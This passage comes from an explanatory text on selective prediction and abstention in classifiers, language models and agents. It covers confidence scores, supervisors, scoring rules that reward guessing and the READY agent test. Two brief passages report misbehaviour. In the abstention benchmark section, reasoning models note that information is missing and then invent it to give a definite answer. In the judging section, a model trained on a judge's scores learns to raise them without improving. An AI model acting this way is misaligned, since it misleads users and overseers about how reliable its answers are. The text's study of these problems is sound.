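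Earlier studies of referral by Leibig and colleagues (2022) and Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) were retrospective too. Such studies can show which cases a system would refer and how many of those cases the model got wrong, but the other terms in the cost formula still have to be assumed. To measure them, a hospital could randomly assign incoming scans to its usual process or to one with the supervisor. It would then record how long referred cases take, what the doctors decide and how the patients fare, including patients whose scans no doctor read.

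### A larger model as the fallback

A system can also send rejected inputs to a larger model. Weiss and Tonella (2023), in *Adopting Two Supervisors for Efficient Use of Large-Scale Remote Deep Neural Networks*, designed such a system for phones and other small devices:

1. A small model on the device makes a prediction.
2. If its confidence is high enough, the first supervisor accepts the prediction.
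3. Otherwise, the device sends the input to a large model on a remote server.
4. A second supervisor accepts the large model's answer or rejects it, in which case the system uses its final fallback, such as asking a person.

A wildlife camera is one example. The small model handles most empty scenes. If fog makes its prediction too uncertain, the picture goes to the large model, which may still recognise a deer. If mud covers the lens, the supervisors of both models reject the picture, and the park staff receive a warning.

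They tested the design on four tasks with models from the time of GPT-3, and measured how many calls to the large model it could save at about the same accuracy as sending everything:

| Task | Parameters, small model | Parameters, large model | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging film reviews | 79,000 | about 13 billion | 45% |
| Sorting software issue reports | 223,000 | 125 million | 40% |
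| Classifying ImageNet photographs | 2.9 million | 119 million | 40% |
| Answering questions about a text | 6 million | 175 billion | 62% |

On two tasks, the combination could beat the large model. For questions that had an answer in the text, the large model alone was right 69.5% of the time. The combined system was right 72.2% of the time when it sent 59% of the questions to the large model. This is possible because the small model gets some inputs right that the large one gets wrong, and the first supervisor accepts enough of those answers.

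On ImageNet, the small model classified 67.8% of photographs correctly and the large model 85.2%. Sending 60% of the photographs to the large model gave about the same accuracy as sending all of them, so each call prevented 0.29 errors on average. Those calls are worthwhile if each costs less than 0.29*L*. Calls for the other 40% would prevent almost no errors.

The large model also gets the harder inputs. If both models are right on 97% of the photographs the first supervisor accepts, the large model's overall accuracy of 85% implies that it is right on only about 77% of the rest. A cost estimate based on its overall accuracy would therefore use an error rate of 15% instead of about 23%.

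The small model has to run on every input, so avoiding 40% of the calls to the large model saves less than 40% of the money. The design is cheaper only if one run of the small model costs less than 40% of a call to the large one. Inputs that need the large model also take longer, since they wait for both. Weiss and Tonella read the savings off curves for the test data, so a threshold chosen beforehand might save slightly less. The curves were smooth, which suggests that a small error in the threshold would make little difference.

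The second supervisor has its own break-even point. Suppose the large model receives 600 of 1,000 photographs and gets 136 wrong, and the second supervisor rejects 100 of its answers, 60 of them wrong. The second supervisor is worth having if 60*L* exceeds 100*r*, where *r* is the cost of the final fallback. The cost of calling the large model doesn't affect this decision, because it has already been incurred.

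Weiss and Tonella compared the full design with a small model that has a single supervisor. In the vast majority of settings, the full design did about as well or better on supervised accuracy, acceptance rate and S-score. A team that already pays for the large model would want to compare the full design with the large model answering every input under one supervisor.

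## Abstention in language models and agents

A supervisor for a language model does the same job as one for an image classifier, but the job is harder to define and measure for text. A right answer can be worded in many ways, so someone has to judge whether an answer is right. Some questions have no answer. The model can also write "I don't know", which makes one network both model and supervisor.

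### Judging text

Researchers usually ask a second language model to compare an answer with a reference, and this judge makes mistakes too. In the running example, the supervisor accepted 820 right predictions and 30 wrong ones. If the judge marks 2% of right answers as wrong and 10% of wrong answers as right, it would count about 43 errors among the accepted predictions, of which 27 are real and 16 are right predictions marked wrong. The measured selective risk would then be 5.1% instead of the true 3.5%.

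A model trained on a judge's scores can also learn to raise those scores without getting better at the task. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) therefore used one judge to train their models and a different one to test them in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*.

Recognising an abstention takes judgement, because a model can decline with a caveat, a question or a partial answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) used a small language model to judge whether each response was an abstention, and it agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If such a judge misclassified 12% of abstentions and 12% of other responses, differences between models would look smaller than they are. A model that declined 90% of unanswerable questions would score about 80%, and one that declined 10% would score about 20%.

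### Questions without an answer

AbstentionBench combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues sort them into six overlapping kinds:

| Kind | Example |
|---|---|
| Answer unknown | How many inhabited planets are there? |
| False premise | When did Einstein win his second Nobel Prize? |
| Out of date | Who won yesterday's match? |
| Subjective | Is tea better than coffee? |
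| Missing context | A sum in words with the numbers left out |
| Unclear intent | When did the king die? |

The only correct response to an unanswerable question is to decline. An evaluation should therefore report results on answerable and unanswerable questions separately. Otherwise a low acceptance rate could mean that the model declines too many answerable questions or that the test contains many unanswerable ones.

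"Not enough evidence" can also be an answer rather than an abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* treats it as one of three verdicts on a scientific claim, along with "supports" and "refutes". This verdict is wrong when there is enough evidence, and the system can withhold it like the other two.

The confidence score in that system handles the verdict "not enough evidence" badly. The system splits a claim into conditions, and a second model estimates how strongly the evidence supports and contradicts each one. The score is the largest gap between support and contradiction among the essential conditions. If a claim has one essential condition and the evidence doesn't mention it, both estimates are close to zero, and so is the score. The system would then withhold the verdict when it is most clearly right.

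Refusing a harmful request is different from abstaining because an answer is likely to be wrong. A model may be able to explain correctly how to make a poison and should still refuse, so a confidence score doesn't help decide whether to refuse. A question about a dog's dose of medicine is harmless, but nobody can answer it without the dog's weight. Kirichenko and colleagues excluded refusals based on safety or policy. A test that mixed the two could credit a model with recognizing questions it can't answer when it had only learned to avoid certain topics.

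### Scores for generated text

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each one a probability. There are several ways to turn these probabilities into one score, and they can rank answers in different orders:

| Answer | Token probabilities | Product | Average (geometric) | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Four of 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B | Three of 1.00, one of 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.70 |
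| C | Ten of 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

The product ranks B first and C last. The average and the lowest value both rank C first, but the average ranks A last and the lowest value ranks B last. The product penalises long answers, while the average can hide one doubtful word among many safe ones.

Token probabilities are also split among different wordings of the same answer. Semantic entropy avoids this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same and calculating the entropy of the groups. Suppose ten answers to a question about a museum's opening year are all worded differently, but seven give 1887, two give 1889 and one gives 1890. The entropy is 0.80 when the answers are grouped by meaning. It would be 2.30, the maximum for ten answers, if each wording counted separately. The method requires generating several answers to each question, and it can't detect an error that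 the model repeats every time.

Supervisors can also use stated confidence, a percentage the model writes next to its answer. A related score, P(True), is the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is true.

A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. It adds almost no computation per answer, but engineers need answers labelled right or wrong to train it, and they need access to the activations, which commercial services rarely give.

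On factual questions, scores that take more computation can be much better at identifying wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues used several scores to withhold the same share of answers. On average across three models and three sets of questions, 59% of the answers withheld using average token probability were wrong, compared with 85% using semantic entropy.

### Uncertainty in function calls

The ranking changes when the output is a command. In function calling, a language model writes a short instruction for another program to run, such as an instruction to transfer money. An error can be impossible to undo, so a supervisor has to act before the program runs the instruction.

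Ye, Aichberger and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling*, tested uncertainty scores on eight models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters. A program can parse each function call and compare it with the correct one, so they didn't need a language model as judge. They report the failure AUROC, normalised AURC and the prediction-rejection ratio, which is the fraction of a perfect ranking's gain that a score achieves up to a given rejection rate. Lower is better for normalised AURC, and higher is better for the other two.

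| Score | AUROC | Normalised AURC | Ratio at 30% rejected | Ratio at 50% rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, all tokens | 0.76 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Token probabilities, meaningful tokens | 0.78 | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.51 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by identical text | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Semantic entropy, grouped by parsed call | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.45 |

Token probabilities over all tokens have a higher AUROC than semantic entropy with parsed calls, but they do worse when 30% of calls are rejected. AUROC depends on how all the calls are ranked, whereas the result at 30% depends on which calls rank lowest. A team that planned to reject up to 30% of calls would have picked the slightly worse score if it had chosen between these two by AUROC.

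The differences are small, however, and the score based on meaningful tokens does best on all four measures. This score multiplies the probabilities of the tokens that specify a function, a parameter or a value, and leaves out tokens that the syntax requires, such as an equals sign. But a paired test across the eight models found no systematic advantage in AUROC over using all tokens.

Ye and colleagues also looked at why repeated answers helped so little. The average token probability was 0.97 in function calls, compared with 0.71 in answers to general-knowledge questions, so the samples were often the same call. In one example, a model added an unwanted year to a search and repeated the mistake in every sample, but the token that introduced the year had a noticeably lower probability than the tokens around it. Tripling the number of samples from 10 to 30 brought semantic entropy level with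 ordinary token probabilities on the solvable requests.

The best score still leaves many errors. On the hardest type of request, rejecting 30% of calls raised accuracy from 79% to 86%. Out of 100 calls, the supervisor would reject about 11 wrong ones and 19 right ones, and let about 10 wrong ones run.

### Deciding before answering

All these scores require the model to answer first. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. This avoids writing answers that the supervisor would discard.

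They ran each model five times on every training problem and labelled the problem "solve" or "delegate" according to the results. They then taught the model to predict the label, either by imitating labelled examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions. They scored the decisions by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". On mathematics, one model with 4 billion parameters scored 0.80 after reinforcement learning. Decisions based on the lowest token probability in a finished answer scored 0.76, and those based on agreement among five answers scored 0.78.

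Training a model to supervise itself can reduce its performance. Models trained to imitate bare labels kept on average only 34% of their original performance in mathematics and 20% in science, while reinforcement learning preserved nearly all of it. Yang and colleagues retested each trained model to find out what it could still solve, because the old labels described the model before training.

A model can delegate at about the right overall rate and still make poor individual decisions. One model trained on explanations from a stronger model chose "solve" for 82.4% of problems and could solve 81.8%. But only 79.0% of its decisions were right, so it would have done better by always choosing "solve".

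The mathematics labels also differ from what most supervisors need, because a problem counted as solvable if at least one of the five attempts was right. A problem that the model has a 20% chance of solving gets that label about two times out of three, although the model's next answer will probably be wrong. For multiple-choice science questions, Yang and colleagues required three right answers out of five.

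### Tests that reward guessing

Language models often answer when they should decline, which may be partly because of how researchers score them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under this rule, even a poor guess has a higher expected score than declining. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining, and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

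They propose telling the model in each question what confidence *t* it needs, and subtracting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

Declining scores 0, so answering is better when its expected score is positive. Multiplying by 1 − *t* gives *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*.

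This is Chow's rule in another form. Compared with a right answer, declining loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + *t*/(1 − *t*) points, which equals 1/(1 − *t*). The loss from declining is therefore 1 − *t* times the loss from an error, so Chow's threshold is *t*.

Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions. Model A abstains on the other 40. Model B guesses on them with a 20% chance of being right each time, so on average it gets 8 more right and 32 wrong.

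| Required confidence | Penalty for an error | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 60 | 68 |
| 50% | 1 | 60 | 36 |
| 75% | 3 | 60 | −28 |
| 90% | 9 | 60 | −220 |

The guessing model wins only when errors are free. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 75%, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 would make answering worthwhile above 67%.)

Stating the required confidence in the question also gives a model without a separate supervisor something like an adjustable threshold. A good model would answer fewer questions and make fewer errors as the requirement rises. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration and leave open whether existing models have it.

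The penalty makes declining the better choice for a model that accurately estimates its chances of being right and chooses responses that maximise its score, but it doesn't guarantee that training will produce such a model.

### Training models to abstain

Zhang and colleagues tested whether it is better to train a model to abstain or to put a supervisor after it. They compared each of three training methods against a threshold on a separate confidence score, at matched acceptance rates. R-Tuning trains the model on examples that contain "I don't know". TruthRL and UCPO use reinforcement learning. TruthRL normally gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for an error.

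A model trained to abstain also learns to answer differently, so they split its selective risk into parts. Let *e* be the starting model's error rate and *c* the acceptance rate. Let *G* be the number of answers that training corrected minus the number it spoiled, as a share of accepted questions, and *D* the share of declined questions that the starting model would have got wrong. Then

selective risk = *e*/*c* − *G* − *D* × (1 − *c*)/*c*.

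Suppose the starting model gets 60 of 100 questions right, and both methods answer 70:

| | Threshold on the starting model | Abstention training |
|---|---|---|
| Declined, starting model wrong | 24 | 24 |
| Declined, starting model right | 6 | 6 |
| Errors corrected by training | 0 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled by training | 0 | 1 |
| Errors left | 16 of 70 (22.9%) | 12 of 70 (17.1%) |

The trained model makes fewer errors entirely because its answers are better, and it is no better at choosing which questions to decline.

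Zhang and colleagues found much the same in practice. On average, 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined were ones the starting model would have got wrong, compared with 84.6% for a threshold on semantic entropy. Training improved the answers themselves by a net 5 percentage points. TruthRL was also better at declining than a threshold on plain token probabilities, so the finding depends on a good confidence score.

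They then built a system called TAPS, which trains the model only to answer correctly and adds a supervisor afterwards. These are average selective risks over three models and three sets of factual questions, each at the acceptance rate of the method in the column heading:

| | R-Tuning | TruthRL | UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention training | 29.0% | 26.9% | 32.0% |
| Starting model, semantic entropy | 23.6% | 31.3% | 24.6% |
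| TAPS, semantic entropy | 22.8% | 27.4% | 25.5% |
| TAPS, probe | 20.9% | 26.0% | 22.6% |

R-Tuning and UCPO did worse than a threshold on the untrained model. TruthRL did better than that threshold but slightly worse than TAPS with a probe. TAPS's lead comes from one of the three models, Qwen3-8B, where its risk was about 5 points lower than TruthRL's. On the other two, TAPS's risk was 0.3 points higher on average. All three models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently.

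The clearer advantage of TAPS is that engineers can move its threshold at any time, whereas a model trained to abstain has a built-in acceptance rate. A supervisor placed after such a model can only lower that rate, because it can't recover answers the model never gave. A fair comparison of supervisors also requires swapping them while keeping the model fixed, which is harder when the model itself is trained to abstain.

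The TruthRL results also show that behaviour can follow the scoring rule only loosely. Zhang and colleagues trained versions with rewards of −0.5, 0 or 0.5 points for declining. By the same arithmetic as before, answering should be worthwhile above a confidence of 25%, 50% or 75%, respectively. Yet in eight of nine cases, the acceptance rates of the three versions differed by less than 5 percentage points. In the ninth, a higher reward for declining raised the share of questions answered from 38% to 46%. Zhang and colleagues cite work that attributes the problem to the learning signal fading during training.

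#### Rewarding the order of answers

Luo and colleagues instead train the model to rank its answers well. For each question in a small batch, the model writes several answers, each with a stated confidence. Their method, Reinforcement Learning for Selection Reward (RLSR), sorts all the answers in the batch by confidence and gives each one a weight from the AURC formula. The weight is added to the reward if the answer is right and subtracted if it is wrong. With six answers, the least confident has a weight of 0.17 and the most confident 2.45, so a mistake in the most confident answer is penalized about 15 times as heavily as one in the least confident.

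Plain AURC would only penalise errors, so Luo and colleagues also reward right answers to teach the model to state high confidence when it is right. They contrast this with an earlier method that rewards calibration, which can leave some wrong answers with higher confidence than right ones.

The total expected reward for a batch is highest when the answers are ranked by their chance of being right. But a higher rank increases a single answer's expected reward whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. Claiming more confidence therefore increases the expected reward for both an answer with a 60% chance and one with a 95% chance, which could make the two hard to tell apart.

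Luo and colleagues report that their method gives a substantially better trade-off between errors and acceptance than training for accuracy or calibration, including on tasks unlike the training data. Because AURC also improves when a model answers more accurately, the split that Zhang and colleagues used would show how much of this gain comes from the ranking.

### How well current models abstain

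In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues tested whether 20 models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, decline questions they should not answer. The models did well on questions whose answer nobody knows but poorly on most other kinds. Llama models with 8 and 405 billion parameters declined almost equally often.

Two models trained to reason declined unanswerable questions 24% less often, on average, than the models they came from, even in mathematics and science. The reasoning models sometimes wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then invented it and gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that reasoning models internally register that a problem can't be solved but don't state this in their output. If that is right, a probe might catch errors that a model's written output doesn't reveal.

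Newer models have replaced the ones Kirichenko and colleagues tested, so the 2025 scores don't describe current systems. In the UtilityBench tests by Lei and colleagues, described in the previous section, newer models still differed widely in how often they answered unanswerable questions, and one answered many more of them with its reasoning mode on.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a system in which a language model works through a task in many steps, using tools such as search or a database, so even small error rates add up. If each step is right 99% of the time and the steps are independent, the chance that all 20 steps are right is 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or about 82%. To raise that chance to 95%, each step would have to be right about 99.7% of the time.

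In practice, an agent's steps are rarely independent. Suppose the agent never fails on 95% of tasks and fails on a fifth of the steps in the other 5%. Its accuracy per step is still 99%, but it now completes about 95% of tasks without an error. Agents can also notice and repair a mistake, or repeat an early misreading in every later step. A team should therefore measure success on whole tasks instead of calculating it from per-step accuracy.

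A supervisor that works well on single predictions can be useless when it checks every step of a task, because false alarms also add up. Consider a task with 20 independent steps, which is handed to a person at the first rejection. If the supervisor catches 70% of errors and rejects 8.9% of correct steps, as in the running example, only about 14% of tasks finish without interruption. If it still catches 70% of errors but rejects only 0.5% of correct steps, 79% finish without interruption, and 94% of those contain no errors.

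Checking the steps where an error does the most harm makes more sense. By Chow's rule, the agent should continue without asking only if the chance of an error is below the harm from an interruption divided by the harm from the error. A confidence of 50% might be enough for a search that someone can easily repeat, while deleting a customer's data might require 99.9%. None of the scores tested above has been shown to be that accurate, so a fixed rule to ask before every deletion is safer.

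### Qualifying an agent with READY

Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a test for whether an agent is fit for a particular job. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment. It looks for the cheapest level of human review at which the agent and its reviewers together reach a target. If *c* is the acceptance rate, *a* the supervised accuracy and *h* the reviewers' success rate on the cases they receive, then

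reliability = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

They tried this on 750 questions about patients' records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent searched the record and gave one of four verdicts ("yes", "no", "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous") with a stated confidence. The test had four steps:

1. Run the agent on every case and record its verdict and confidence.
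2. On half of the cases, find the threshold that needs the least review while estimated reliability is at least 5 points above the target.
3. Fix this threshold and apply it to the other half.
4. Qualify the system only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reaches the target.

They assumed that reviewers would get 90% of their cases right. These are four of the 16 systems, with a target of 76%:

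| | Accuracy alone | Failure AUROC | Sent to review | Reliability | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 0.681 | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 0.601 | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 0.652 | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 0.563 | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 are almost equally accurate, but GPT-5.4 needs a third more review. With 10,000 cases a month and ten minutes per review, that is an extra 160 hours of work each month. This is probably because Sonnet 5's stated confidence better separates its right verdicts from its wrong ones. By the reliability formula, about 84% of Sonnet 5's accepted verdicts were right, compared with 78% of GPT-5.4's.

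GLM-5.2 reached the target on average but failed because its lower bound was too low. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five different confidence values, and the only threshold that met the requirement sent everything to a person, so it technically passed without the agent deciding anything.

Coarse confidence values also make review rates at a single target hard to compare. Qwen 3.7 Plus and MiniMax M3 had the same accuracy, and Qwen had the better AUROC, but Qwen's review rate was 61.9% and MiniMax's was 33.9% because the nearest threshold available to Qwen was far stricter than necessary. Chatrath and colleagues therefore recommend comparing systems over a range of targets.

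Stated confidence was a modest guide to whether each of the 16 systems was right, with AUROCs from 0.563 to 0.711. These AUROCs had almost no relation to the systems' accuracy, so a team can't choose an agent by accuracy and assume that its confidence will be useful.

#### The assumption about reviewers

The results depend heavily on the assumption that reviewers succeed 90% of the time. The clinicians in the previous section did far worse on the cases they received, although their task was different.

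Chatrath and colleagues report how accurate reviewers must be for each system to pass. Sonnet 5 passes if reviewers are right on at least 68% of cases, while GPT-5.4 requires at least 81%. If reviewers were right on 75%, only five of the 16 systems would qualify at the chosen thresholds, down from 15.

The assumption that reviewers are 90% reliable also limited every system tested to at most 90% reliability, because even the systems' most confident verdicts were less reliable than that. At a target of 85%, every system sent more than 90% of cases to review, partly because the 5-point margin raised the requirement to 90%, the level reviewers were assumed to reach by themselves.

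#### Handing over during a task

In this test, the agent always finished before anyone reviewed its work, so Chatrath and colleagues could run each agent once and try many thresholds on the saved results. Changing the reliability target or the assumed success rate also requires only a new calculation.

If a person can step in during a task, each handover changes what the agent does next. Saved runs can't show what would have happened under a different handover rule, so the team has to run or simulate the agent again for every rule it wants to compare. Chatrath and colleagues describe how READY would handle this but did not test it. A team could start with one or two simple rules, such as having the agent ask before any irreversible step, and measure completed tasks, undetected errors and the reviewers' time under each.
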